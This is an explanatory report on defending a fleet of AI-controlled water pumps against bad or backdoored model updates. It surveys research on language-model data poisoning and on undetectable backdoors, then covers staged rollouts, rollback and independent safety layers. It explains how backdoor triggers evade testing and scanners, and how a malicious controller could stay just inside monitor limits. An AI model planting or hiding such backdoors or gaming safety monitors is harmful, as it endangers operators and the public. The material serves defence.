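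*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applicants, but this test would not reveal that the supplier can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

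A trigger for a fleet of pumps would probably be less exact than one sequence in 10²⁴, because sensors are noisy and an attacker who wants thousands of pumps to fail together needs a condition they can all meet at about the same time. Engineers can list and test conditions of this kind, such as a heatwave, the return of power after a blackout, a restart after an update, or the same odd reading arriving at many sites. A few hundred of these tests may be more likely to expose a hidden trigger than another million random ones.

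### The 250-document experiment

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data may need surprisingly few of them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, run by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text to try to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

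The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size. The poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

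The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments where the trigger had other effects. In one, it made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small set of examples) so that a trigger made them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. These models also behaved normally when given phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would probably have noticed nothing.

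Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They also did not establish whether more complicated behaviour would require more poisoned data.

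The experiment is only indirect evidence about models that control machines. Language models learn from web pages that almost anyone can write, whereas the pump model learns mostly from the company's own sensors. Someone who tampered with the sensors in one town would change the readings, but the company's software or staff would usually still decide which pump speed counts as correct. Gibberish is also easier to produce than a harmful pump speed, which would have to look plausible enough to get past simple limits.

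The finding most likely to apply to pumps is that adding clean data does little to reduce the effect of poisoned data. If so, collecting readings from more towns would not make the model safer, and the company would do better to limit how many training examples any one site or supplier can contribute. A company that builds its controller on a large published model faces the risk more directly, because the controller inherits the effects of any poisoned data used to train that model.

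Later work suggests that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sequences of 16 numbers, which resemble sensor readings more than a trigger phrase does. The trigger was a high value in one secret position. After training on 100 trigger examples, the models could tell triggers from other sequences only 53% to 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 10,000 examples, they managed 86% to 94%. When the trigger depended on a secret formula involving all 16 numbers, every model still performed at chance level after 10,000 examples. The counts aren't directly comparable with the 250-document experiment, which poisoned a different stage of training, but a subtle trigger can take far more data than a fixed phrase.

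### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

A tester might hope that a good enough scanner could find any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is impossible in some cases, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. By *undetectable* they mean that no program with a realistic running time can tell the altered model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. (Formally, the program's running time may grow only as a fixed power of the model's size.)

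"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows how a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier if the tester can't look inside it. The supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input, and the check takes over the output when the signature is valid. Only the holder of the private key can produce such an input. Anyone else could run tests for centuries without finding an input on which the altered and honest models differ.

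If a water utility buys a sealed controller and can only feed it readings and watch the pump, it cannot rule out a backdoor, however long it tests. The controller's maker has the model's weights and might notice the extra parts that check signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

The second result is stronger because it holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The supplier follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. These look random to anyone without the secret key, but they contain a pattern that lets the key's holder change the model's output by slightly altering the input.

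Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a maker who can inspect the model's weights, but only for two simple types of network, in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer learns from data. Most modern models are deeper and adjust all their layers during training, and it is an open question whether this kind of backdoor would survive that. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible holds in full only for a buyer who can query the model but not inspect its weights.

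Both methods require a malicious trainer, or an intruder with similar access. They also require someone to alter the model's input to trigger the attack. For a fleet of pumps, that means changing readings at thousands of sites, which would be difficult unless the attacker also controlled the network that carries them.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

The first result assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. In late 2026, the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The blog post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning, but that nobody appears to have "cracked"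 encryption. Even if one signature scheme were broken, an attacker could build the same backdoor with another, so the result would hold unless every one-way function failed.

The stronger result for one of the two network types depends on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and it is hard to find an unusually short step from one point to another. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a new quantum attack on some lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of the lattices behind several current encryption standards. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its other findings strengthened the case that those lattices are secure.

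The backdoor proof relies on lattices without special structure, so it still holds. Another claim, of a fast quantum attack on a related problem, caused alarm for about a week before it appeared to fail, according to the podcast notes for Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*.

For the other network type, the proof depends on the *planted clique* problem. Someone takes a random graph of n points, secretly picks k of them and links every pair in that group, and the task is to find the group. Nobody knows an efficient method when k is much smaller than the square root of n, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). Researchers have also proved that several broad families of methods fail.

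That paper appeared in September 2026. A month later, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture that computer scientists had trusted for decades. The evidence for planted clique doesn't rest on that hypothesis, but the refutation is a reason to be less confident in any conjecture we believe mainly because no one has disproved it for a long time.

If one of these assumptions failed, the proof that a working scanner cannot exist would no longer hold, but someone would still have to build one.

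### What scanners can find

An attacker who can only poison training data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than one who controls the training computers. Kaneko proved that no cryptographic barrier can protect the trigger when it reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with access to the model and the same number of correctly labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule.

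Kaneko's experiments fit the proof. When the trigger depended on one secret position, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Kaneko also tried three published attacks designed to evade particular detectors. The attackers' average accuracy on these ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

Defenders have difficulty getting examples of the trigger. Kaneko tested getting them with Piccolo, a 2022 tool that searches a model for inputs likely to set off a backdoor. Each trigger consisted of one to ten pieces of text that all had to be present. For triggers with one or two pieces, Piccolo's examples worked as well as true ones. For three to eight pieces, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine pieces, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

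Piccolo had an advantage in these tests because Kaneko gave it the harmful output to look for. Someone testing a chatbot usually wouldn't know that output, but someone testing a pump might, because only a few outputs could do serious harm, such as stopping the pump or running it at full speed. The pump company could therefore search for inputs that push the model to those extremes, then check whether a sensible controller would react the same way. But Piccolo searches for text, so the company would need a tool that searches for patterns in sensor readings.

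These percentages measure how well a defender can reconstruct a trigger rule, not how often a scanner would detect a backdoor in an unknown model or raise a false alarm about a clean one. A buyer should ask what kinds of models and triggers the developers tested the scanner on. A tool that does well on language models with trigger phrases may be useless on the AI model in a pump.

False alarms matter because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one release in 1,000 contains a backdoor. Out of 1,000 releases, the scanner would flag about 50 clean ones and, most likely, the backdoored one, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

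A false-alarm rate of 5% would be manageable for the pump company. If it released 12 versions a year, it would have a false alarm about once every 20 months. Each time, it could delay the release, retrain the model from recorded data on separate computers, and compare the two versions on the inputs that the scanner flagged. But a public hub that scanned a million models with the same tool would have about 50,000 false alarms.

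When the scanner finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. The true reduction could be much smaller, because a careful attacker would run the same scanner first and keep changing the backdoor until the scanner missed it.

Kaneko's proof also does not cover an intruder who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights, so that testers cannot trigger the backdoor even when they have the whole model. Protecting the build system and the stored weights therefore matters more than a scanner's results on poisoned models would suggest.

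### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A company can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

A simple approach is to train the model further on clean data. The language-switching experiment suggests that this can weaken a backdoor, though perhaps slowly. A malicious trainer can also prevent the weakening. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives identical outputs but isn't changed by the standard training method. But a defender would notice that training wasn't changing the weights, which would be a good reason to reject the model.

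Another approach, *randomised smoothing*, runs the model on several copies of an input, each with small random changes, and averages the answers. For a pump, this could mean averaging the speeds the model recommends for slightly different pressure readings. Smoothing prevents a tiny change in a reading from causing a large change in speed. It works only if the random changes are larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but larger random changes make the model less accurate. As the 2024 paper points out, an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs close to a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

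In the 2024 paper's own method, the user asks the model about random inputs from across its normal range and works out the answer from the responses. The paper's example is a program that adds numbers on a scale that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. An attacker who has corrupted the program's answer for x + y gains almost nothing, because the user is very unlikely to ask for that sum directly.

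The probability that all three answers are correct is 0.85³, or about 61%. If the user repeats the process 101 times with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be wrong at most about 1% of the time.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that versions of this method also work for models, without access to the weights and even when nobody can detect the backdoor. The proofs require the model to be accurate on most inputs, and the true relationship between inputs and correct outputs to be close to one of a few simple forms, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. They call the results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems, and nobody has a comparable proof for steering a car through traffic.

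The right speed for a water pump might roughly follow a linear formula based on pressure and flow, at least in normal conditions. If so, the company may not need a neural network for that part of the job. Engineers could fit the formula directly, and a reviewer could read all of its few numbers to see whether someone had changed one.

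## Releasing in stages and stopping a bad update

Some faults and backdoors will get through testing, so the pump company should limit how many controllers a bad release can reach. CrowdStrike, a US security company, had no such limit on one type of update in July 2024, and a faulty one crashed millions of computers within an hour and a half.

### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. It includes AI models, but the file that caused the failure contained detection rules written by the company's engineers. CrowdStrike sends new rules separately from the program so it can respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

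CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company introduced a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, although Falcon's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule had a *wildcard* in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the missing value.

The tests missed the mismatch for the same reason. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position, and the stress test used a rule designed to match any value. The first few sets of rules that CrowdStrike sent customers also worked. A program called the Content Validator checked each new rule, but its checks were based on the definition and on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs.

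On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st item in a list. The list had only 20 items, so Falcon read memory past the end of it and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next few days.

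Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but it did little for those that had. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so most affected computers crashed again before they could fetch the corrected file. Someone usually had to start each computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type a 48-digit key. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, the number of computers running Falcon was back to about 99% of its earlier level. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repair was nearly complete.

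CrowdStrike's report, dated 6 August 2024, lists a change for each weakness it found:

| Weakness | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of inputs in the definition with the number in the code | The software that builds Falcon now compares them | In use from 27 July |
| Falcon could read past the end of the list | Falcon checks the length of the list first | Added 25 July; due to reach all affected versions by 9 August |
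| The Content Validator assumed 21 inputs | It will reject rules that need more inputs than Falcon supplies | Due by 19 August |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st position | Tests try a specific value in every position | Done by 6 August |
| New rules did not go out in stages | Rules go to a small test group, then to larger groups, with a wait after each | Done by 6 August |
| Customers had little control over new rules | Customers can choose where and when to install them | Done by 6 August |

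Any of the first four changes would probably have prevented the crash. The staged rollout would only have limited the damage, but it would also have worked against faults nobody had thought of. If CrowdStrike had sent the rules to 1% of the computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed.

CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could keep some of their computers on an older version. Neither precaution helped, because CrowdStrike sent the rules by a faster route that bypassed both. The pump company could make the same mistake if it released model weights in stages but sent new operating limits or settings to every pump at once.

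According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company and an outside reviewer found that an attacker could not have exploited the bug. But an intruder who could publish rules could have sent them to the same devices that the company's own engineers could reach.

### Planning the stages

Suppose the pump company's fleet has grown to 100,000 controllers. It might release a new model on this schedule:

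| Day | Controllers on the new version | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 (1%) | 7 days |
| 7 | 10,000 (10%) | 7 days |
| 14 | 40,000 (40%) | 7 days |
| 21 | 80,000 (80%) | 21 days |
| 42 | 100,000 (100%) | – |

Suppose a company sends an update to 1,000 of its customers' 100,000 pumps and waits before sending it to the rest. If the new version stops pumps within hours, it stops only those 1,000. Later stages can be larger because the company has more evidence by then, but no stage should add more pumps than customers could run by hand if all the added pumps failed.

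The first group has to resemble the rest of the fleet, so it should include every type of controller and pump, hot and cold places, and large and small towns. The company should choose sites at random within each type, because volunteers may have newer equipment and better staff. If a station has two pumps, they should be in different stages so that one keeps running the old version.

The update server then checks for problems such as unexpected restarts, abnormal water pressure, or staff switching to manual control more often. It should compare the updated controllers with those still on the old version over the same hours, so that the effects of a heatwave, for example, aren't mistaken for a fault in the update. It should also treat a missing report as a failure, because a crashed controller can't send an error report. A malicious version could falsely report that the controller is working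 normally, so at least one signal, such as pressure from a separate sensor, should reach the company without passing through the updated software.

To halt a bad rollout automatically, the company must decide in advance how many failures are too many. Suppose 0.2% of controllers restart unexpectedly on a normal day, which is 2 in a group of 1,000. If the server halts the rollout after 8 or more restarts in a day, chance alone will cause a halt on about one day in 900. If the new version raises the rate to 1.5%, or 15 restarts a day, there is a 98% chance that the server halts the rollout on the first day.

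But if the new version only doubles the rate to 4 restarts a day, the server would halt on 5% of days. A second rule that halts after 26 or more restarts in a week would catch the doubled rate about two times in three, with a false alarm roughly once in 400 weeks.

Rare faults are harder to catch. Waymo's school-bus fault led to only 12 known citations in about eight weeks across the whole driverless fleet. If only 1% of the fleet, or 31 cars, had received that version, the expected number of citations in the same period would have been about 0.12. There were probably more errors than citations, but a first group of 31 cars could easily have shown none, so the later stages matter more than the first for faults like this.

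The server should be able to halt a rollout at any time without human approval, but only people should be able to resume it. An intruder might fake a wave of failures to block a security fix, so staff would need to check whether the pumps had really failed.

An intruder who controls the update server could also skip the stages and offer the new version to every controller at once. To prevent this, each controller could store its stage in the schedule and check the release date in the signed manifest. A controller in the fourth stage would reject any version less than 21 days old. The intruder could get around this only by signing a package with a false date, which requires the offline keys.

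### Faults that wait

A staged rollout works only if the fault appears before the last stage. Suppose an attacker hides a backdoor that activates 30 days after the first release. If the company has finished its rollout by then, all 100,000 pumps fail. On the schedule above, 20,000 controllers still have the earlier version on day 30 and keep working, while the other 80,000 fail.

If the company has spread those 20,000 pumps evenly, so that 20% of the pumps in every region keep running, each town may still have some water. A region with no working pumps would have to wait for repairs. The running pumps also give the company a comparison group, which makes it much easier to tell that the new version caused the failure.

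But the company doesn't know when the backdoor will activate. An attacker who has read the schedule can choose day 50, or a later date if the company waits longer. The company could instead keep 20% of the fleet one version behind at all times. With monthly releases, most pumps would replace the altered version after a month, so a backdoor set for day 50 would affect only the 20,000 pumps that had just received it. This works only if the next version hasn't inherited the backdoor and the intruder no longer has access to the build system.

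Microsoft had an accident of this kind on 12 November 2026, when an old fault disabled much of its email service. In July, the company had updated the gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, though, a defect made parts of Windows wait for each other until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on powerful servers, and Microsoft had mostly tested weaker ones.

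According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the load became heavy enough because planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Each server that failed passed its traffic to another, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report.

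Waiting longer could not realistically have exposed this defect, because the service kept working until the three conditions occurred together. To find it, Microsoft would have needed to test its most powerful servers under extreme load. The pump company would likewise miss any defect triggered by a rare condition that doesn't occur during a six-week rollout.

### When going back doesn't work

Once the company spots a bad version, it will want to return the fleet to the previous one. A rollback works only if the devices can still start, the company still controls the update channel, and an older version is safe to run.

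Many devices can recover from a bad update because they have two storage slots. The device's controller installs the new version in the empty slot and starts it, while the old version stays in the other. If the new version doesn't confirm within, say, ten minutes that it can read the sensors and run the motor, a separate timer restarts the controller from the old slot. This recovery doesn't require a site visit or a network connection.

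The timer and the program that chooses the slot must be outside the update's control. Otherwise, a malicious version could switch off the timer or erase the old copy. Two slots also give little protection against a version that starts normally and misbehaves a month later, because it will already have passed the timer's check. Someone would then have to order the devices to return to the old slot.

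An intruder who controls the update channel could block the company's order, or tell the controllers to install the bad version again. Viasat's modems lost their connection, so a remote repair could not reach them. The company could prepare by giving each utility a way to switch to the old slot at the pump, without a message from the company. Otherwise, technicians would have to visit each site.

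The third problem is that the older version may have a known security hole. Suppose version 42 of the pump software fixes a hole in version 41 but contains a bad model. If the company goes back to 41, it reopens the hole on every pump and effectively tells attackers where to look. A better option would be to combine the model from version 41 with the repaired code from version 42. The company can do this quickly only if it has kept the model and the code separate and already tested the combination.

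A bad update becomes harder to reverse as time passes. According to Constantin, Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that the company's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier. By November, the servers had presumably received many other changes that Microsoft wanted to keep. Engineers had to write a new update that returned only the faulty part of Windows to its earlier state. Even then, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. A pump fleet could have a similar problem if thousands of pumps restarted and drew power or refilled their tanks at the same time, so the company should restore pumps in stages too.

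### How airlines reverted 6,000 aircraft

In November 2025, airlines showed that a very large fleet can return to older software in days when the older version is sound and trained staff can reach every machine. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Mexico to New Jersey had suddenly dropped its nose and lost height without any command from the pilots. At least 15 people went to hospital after it landed in Florida.

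Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in a computer that moves the aircraft's elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that make it climb, descend and roll. The weakness was in a recent version of that computer's software. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might be affected, more than half of those in service. The European aviation regulator ordered airlines to fix each aircraft before it next carried passengers.

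For most aircraft, the fix was to reload the previous software version, which took two to three hours. Some older aircraft needed replacement hardware, about 900 according to early reports, though the true number seems to have been lower. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft still needed the fix. Several airlines cancelled flights, but the disruption was mild for an order covering so many aircraft.

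At two and a half hours each, 6,000 aircraft need 15,000 hours of work, or about 1,900 eight-hour days for one mechanic. That is close to the 2,000 working days one technician would need to visit the pump company's original 10,000 controllers. Airlines finished in about three days because aircraft gather at airports that already have mechanics, and many teams could work at once. But the pumps are scattered, and most small utilities have no one trained to reload a controller.

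Finding the cause took much longer than reversing it, and the fleet kept flying for the 29 days between the JetBlue flight and the order. Airlines could also keep everyone safe simply by grounding the aircraft, but a water utility can't switch off its pumps for a weekend while it waits for a repair.

The software in this case was ordinary flight-control code that nobody had tampered with. Mechanics loaded the older version aircraft by aircraft, so they didn't depend on a remote channel that an attacker might have controlled. This was slower than a remote rollback but would have been more dependable after an attack.

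### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's failure was the first of several in the same week. The table lists the cause that each organisation or its officials gave, mostly as reported in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other online services | A defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load |
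| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and communications data; the agency grounded all US flights | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online transactions, with delays at several other banks | A "software bug" |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Applications that pilots use | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update |
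| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | A classified internal network, which slowed down | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The FAA case had the most visible effects. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the ground stop lasted more than four hours and that airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a contractor had accidentally caused the failure while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

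Bedford gives a fuller account in Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026). He says a technician in Arkansas was installing a router on a fibre line, unaware that the line had a defect. When the router failed to configure properly, he forced the installation through. The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages, which disrupted signals at 17 of the agency's 22 regional centres.

The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said it believed the device had worked as the installer configured it. Each company has a reason to blame something else, but L3Harris and the FAA agree that the new router caused more messages than the network could handle.

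Officials said technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times before without trouble. This is a kind of staged rollout, but 68 successes only rule out a failure rate above about 4% per installation, with 95% confidence. The earlier sites may also not have had a defective fibre line. The FAA could have limited the damage by making sure a fault at one site couldn't spread to the rest of the network.

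Several outages so close together led to speculation about a cyberattack. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told lawmakers they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. It also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said no criminal or foreign country was involved.

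No public evidence contradicts them. The Microsoft and FAA failures now have specific technical explanations that don't require an attacker. Chase, United and Marriott gave causes too general for outsiders to check. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. An early denial also can't rule out an attack, since the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for months. But missing details are not evidence of an attack, and the simplest explanation is that large organisations had several unrelated failures in one week.

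Clayton's more specific explanation, according to Deutscher, is that companies are now patching security holes on a "much larger scale" than before. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months, so administrators have to install more fixes with less time to prepare each one. The general trend is plausible, but it doesn't closely match the known cases. The FAA's contractor was replacing old cables, and neither Chase nor United publicly tied its problem to a security patch.

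### How quickly to send a security fix

Even if patching did not cause most of those outages, the pump company still has to decide how fast to send its own fixes. Waiting gives it time to notice a bad update, but also gives attackers time to use the hole the update would close. AI makes waiting more dangerous because attackers can use the same kind of model to find holes or to work out what a published fix repairs.

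A rough calculation can show which danger is greater. Suppose a fix has a 0.5% chance of containing a fault that disables every pump that installs it, and that the fault would show within six hours. Suppose also that attackers have a 1% chance each week of using the hole to disable every pump without the fix. The company can compare the expected number of lost pumps under three plans:

| Plan | Lost to a bad fix | Lost to the hole | Total |
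|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 at once | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| The six-week schedule | 5 | About 3,090 | About 3,095 |
| 1% first, 10% after six hours, the rest after a day | 5 | About 130 | About 135 |

On these numbers, the six-week schedule is worse than having no stages. It leaves 99% of the fleet open to attack in the first week, 90% in the second, 60% in the third and 20% in each of the last three, which is equivalent to exposing the whole fleet for 3.09 weeks. The one-day rollout does best because it catches the obvious faults and fixes the vulnerability quickly.

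The result depends on how likely an attack is. If the weekly chance were 0.1%, the six-week schedule would lose about 314 pumps, fewer than the all-at-once plan. The two plans would lose the same number at about 0.16% a week. The one-day rollout still does best at 0.1%, with about 18 lost pumps, but only because the calculation leaves out faults that take longer than six hours to appear. The company rarely knows these probabilities well, but it can often tell whether attackers are already using a security hole and whether they can reach it from the internet.

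The company therefore needs two schedules. A new model that saves some electricity can take six weeks, because a delay does little harm. A fix for a security flaw that attackers are using should take a day or two and change as little as possible, so that engineers can review every altered line of code. It should not include new model weights, because nobody can review those line by line.

Some sites won't be able to follow the fast schedule. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) warned that businesses will struggle to upgrade ageing computer systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in software. Until a fix is ready, a utility could block outside connections to an old controller without changing its software.

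Companies can also invest in faster recovery. *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage* (Giret, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to change its systems so that it can deal with major outages within an hour. If the pump company could restore its fleet that fast, a bad fix would do less harm, so the company could send urgent fixes sooner.

An attacker who gets into the company would want to use the fast schedule, because a malicious package labelled as an urgent fix would reach all 100,000 pumps in a day. The controllers should therefore require more signatures for an urgent release than for a normal one, for example four of five instead of two of three. They should also reject any urgent package that contains new model weights or wider operating limits. Even an urgent release should start with 1% of the fleet, since six hours would have been more than enough to expose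 CrowdStrike's faulty rule.

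## Adding limits and backups that the same update cannot disable

The pump company should plan for thousands of pumps running a bad model at the same time, even if it tests and stages its releases carefully. An independent safety layer can keep that model from doing serious harm by blocking dangerous commands, but only if the update that delivered the model can't also change the safety layer.

The oldest safety layers contain no software, so a software update cannot alter them. A relief valve has a spring that gives way above a certain pressure and lets water out. A mechanical stop keeps a valve from closing completely, and a relay (an electrically operated switch) can cut a motor's power when the pressure gets too high. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* points out that mechanical devices limit the damage even after an attacker takes over a plant's electronic safety controllers.

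Refineries and chemical plants also have a *safety instrumented system*. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* describes it as a set of sensors, controllers and final devices, such as valves, that bring a process to a safe state when readings cross fixed limits. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis, says these controllers resemble ordinary industrial ones, but engineers build them to fail predictably, often with several processors. Like a household circuit breaker, the system acts without human approval.

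Shutting down is usually the safe choice for a refinery, but not for a water pump. A malicious model could push every pump to its pressure limit so that the safety systems switch them all off. Each pump therefore needs a backup that can keep it running.

### A simple controller behind the complex one

One such arrangement, called *Simplex*, has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment and for updating control software while a machine is running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

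In the pump, the AI model would be the high-performance controller. The simple one could follow a single formula that aims for a pressure of 5 bar:

speed = 70% + 10% × (5 − pressure in bar), but never below 40% or above 90%

At 4 bar the pump runs at 80% of full speed, and at 6 bar it runs at 60%. An engineer can check this controller's full behaviour in a few minutes. It can't save electricity or recognise a burst pipe, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not match the advanced controller's abilities, as long as it can keep the system safe or make it safe again.

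The hardest part is deciding when to switch, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). Suppose the town's pipes can withstand 10 bar, a relief valve opens at 9 bar, and the pressure can rise by at most 0.4 bar per second. The monitor needs half a second to react, and the pump needs another two to slow down. The pressure could rise by 1 bar in those 2.5 seconds, so the monitor has to switch at 8 bar or less to keep the relief valve from opening. If the company set the limit at 6.5 bar to be safer, ordinary surges might keep triggering it.

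The monitor also needs a lower limit. If the pressure stays below 3 bar for 30 seconds, the simple controller could take over and run the pump at 90%. This would have kept water flowing when the bad model in the opening example misclassified the morning rise in demand as a burst pipe. But after a real burst, the pump would send water into the street under the same rule until someone arrived.

A self-driving car's monitor has to check more than one number. *Real-Time Reachability* describes a computer that repeatedly calculates everywhere the car could go in the next few moments. If any of those places overlaps with an obstacle or with where another vehicle might be, a simpler controller that avoids collisions takes over.

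In traditional Simplex, the simple controller then stays in charge permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it after a mistake. This makes sense for a model that occasionally makes errors. But a malicious model that regained control automatically could cause trouble repeatedly, so a person at the utility should decide when to switch back.

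Researchers disagree about how thoroughly engineers must check the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switch, and another that assumes nothing about the backup's safety. Its example of a simple backup is Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling up. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks made during operation can replace advance proof of the backup's safety. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding despite sometimes giving unsafe commands. The pump company has little reason to rely on such checks, because its backup is simple enough to verify in advance.

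### What a limit cannot stop

A malicious model can still do some harm without crossing a limit. It could hold the pressure at 3.1 bar all day, which would leave people on upper floors with only a trickle of water but never trigger the backup. It could also repeatedly speed up and slow down the pump, which wears out pipes.

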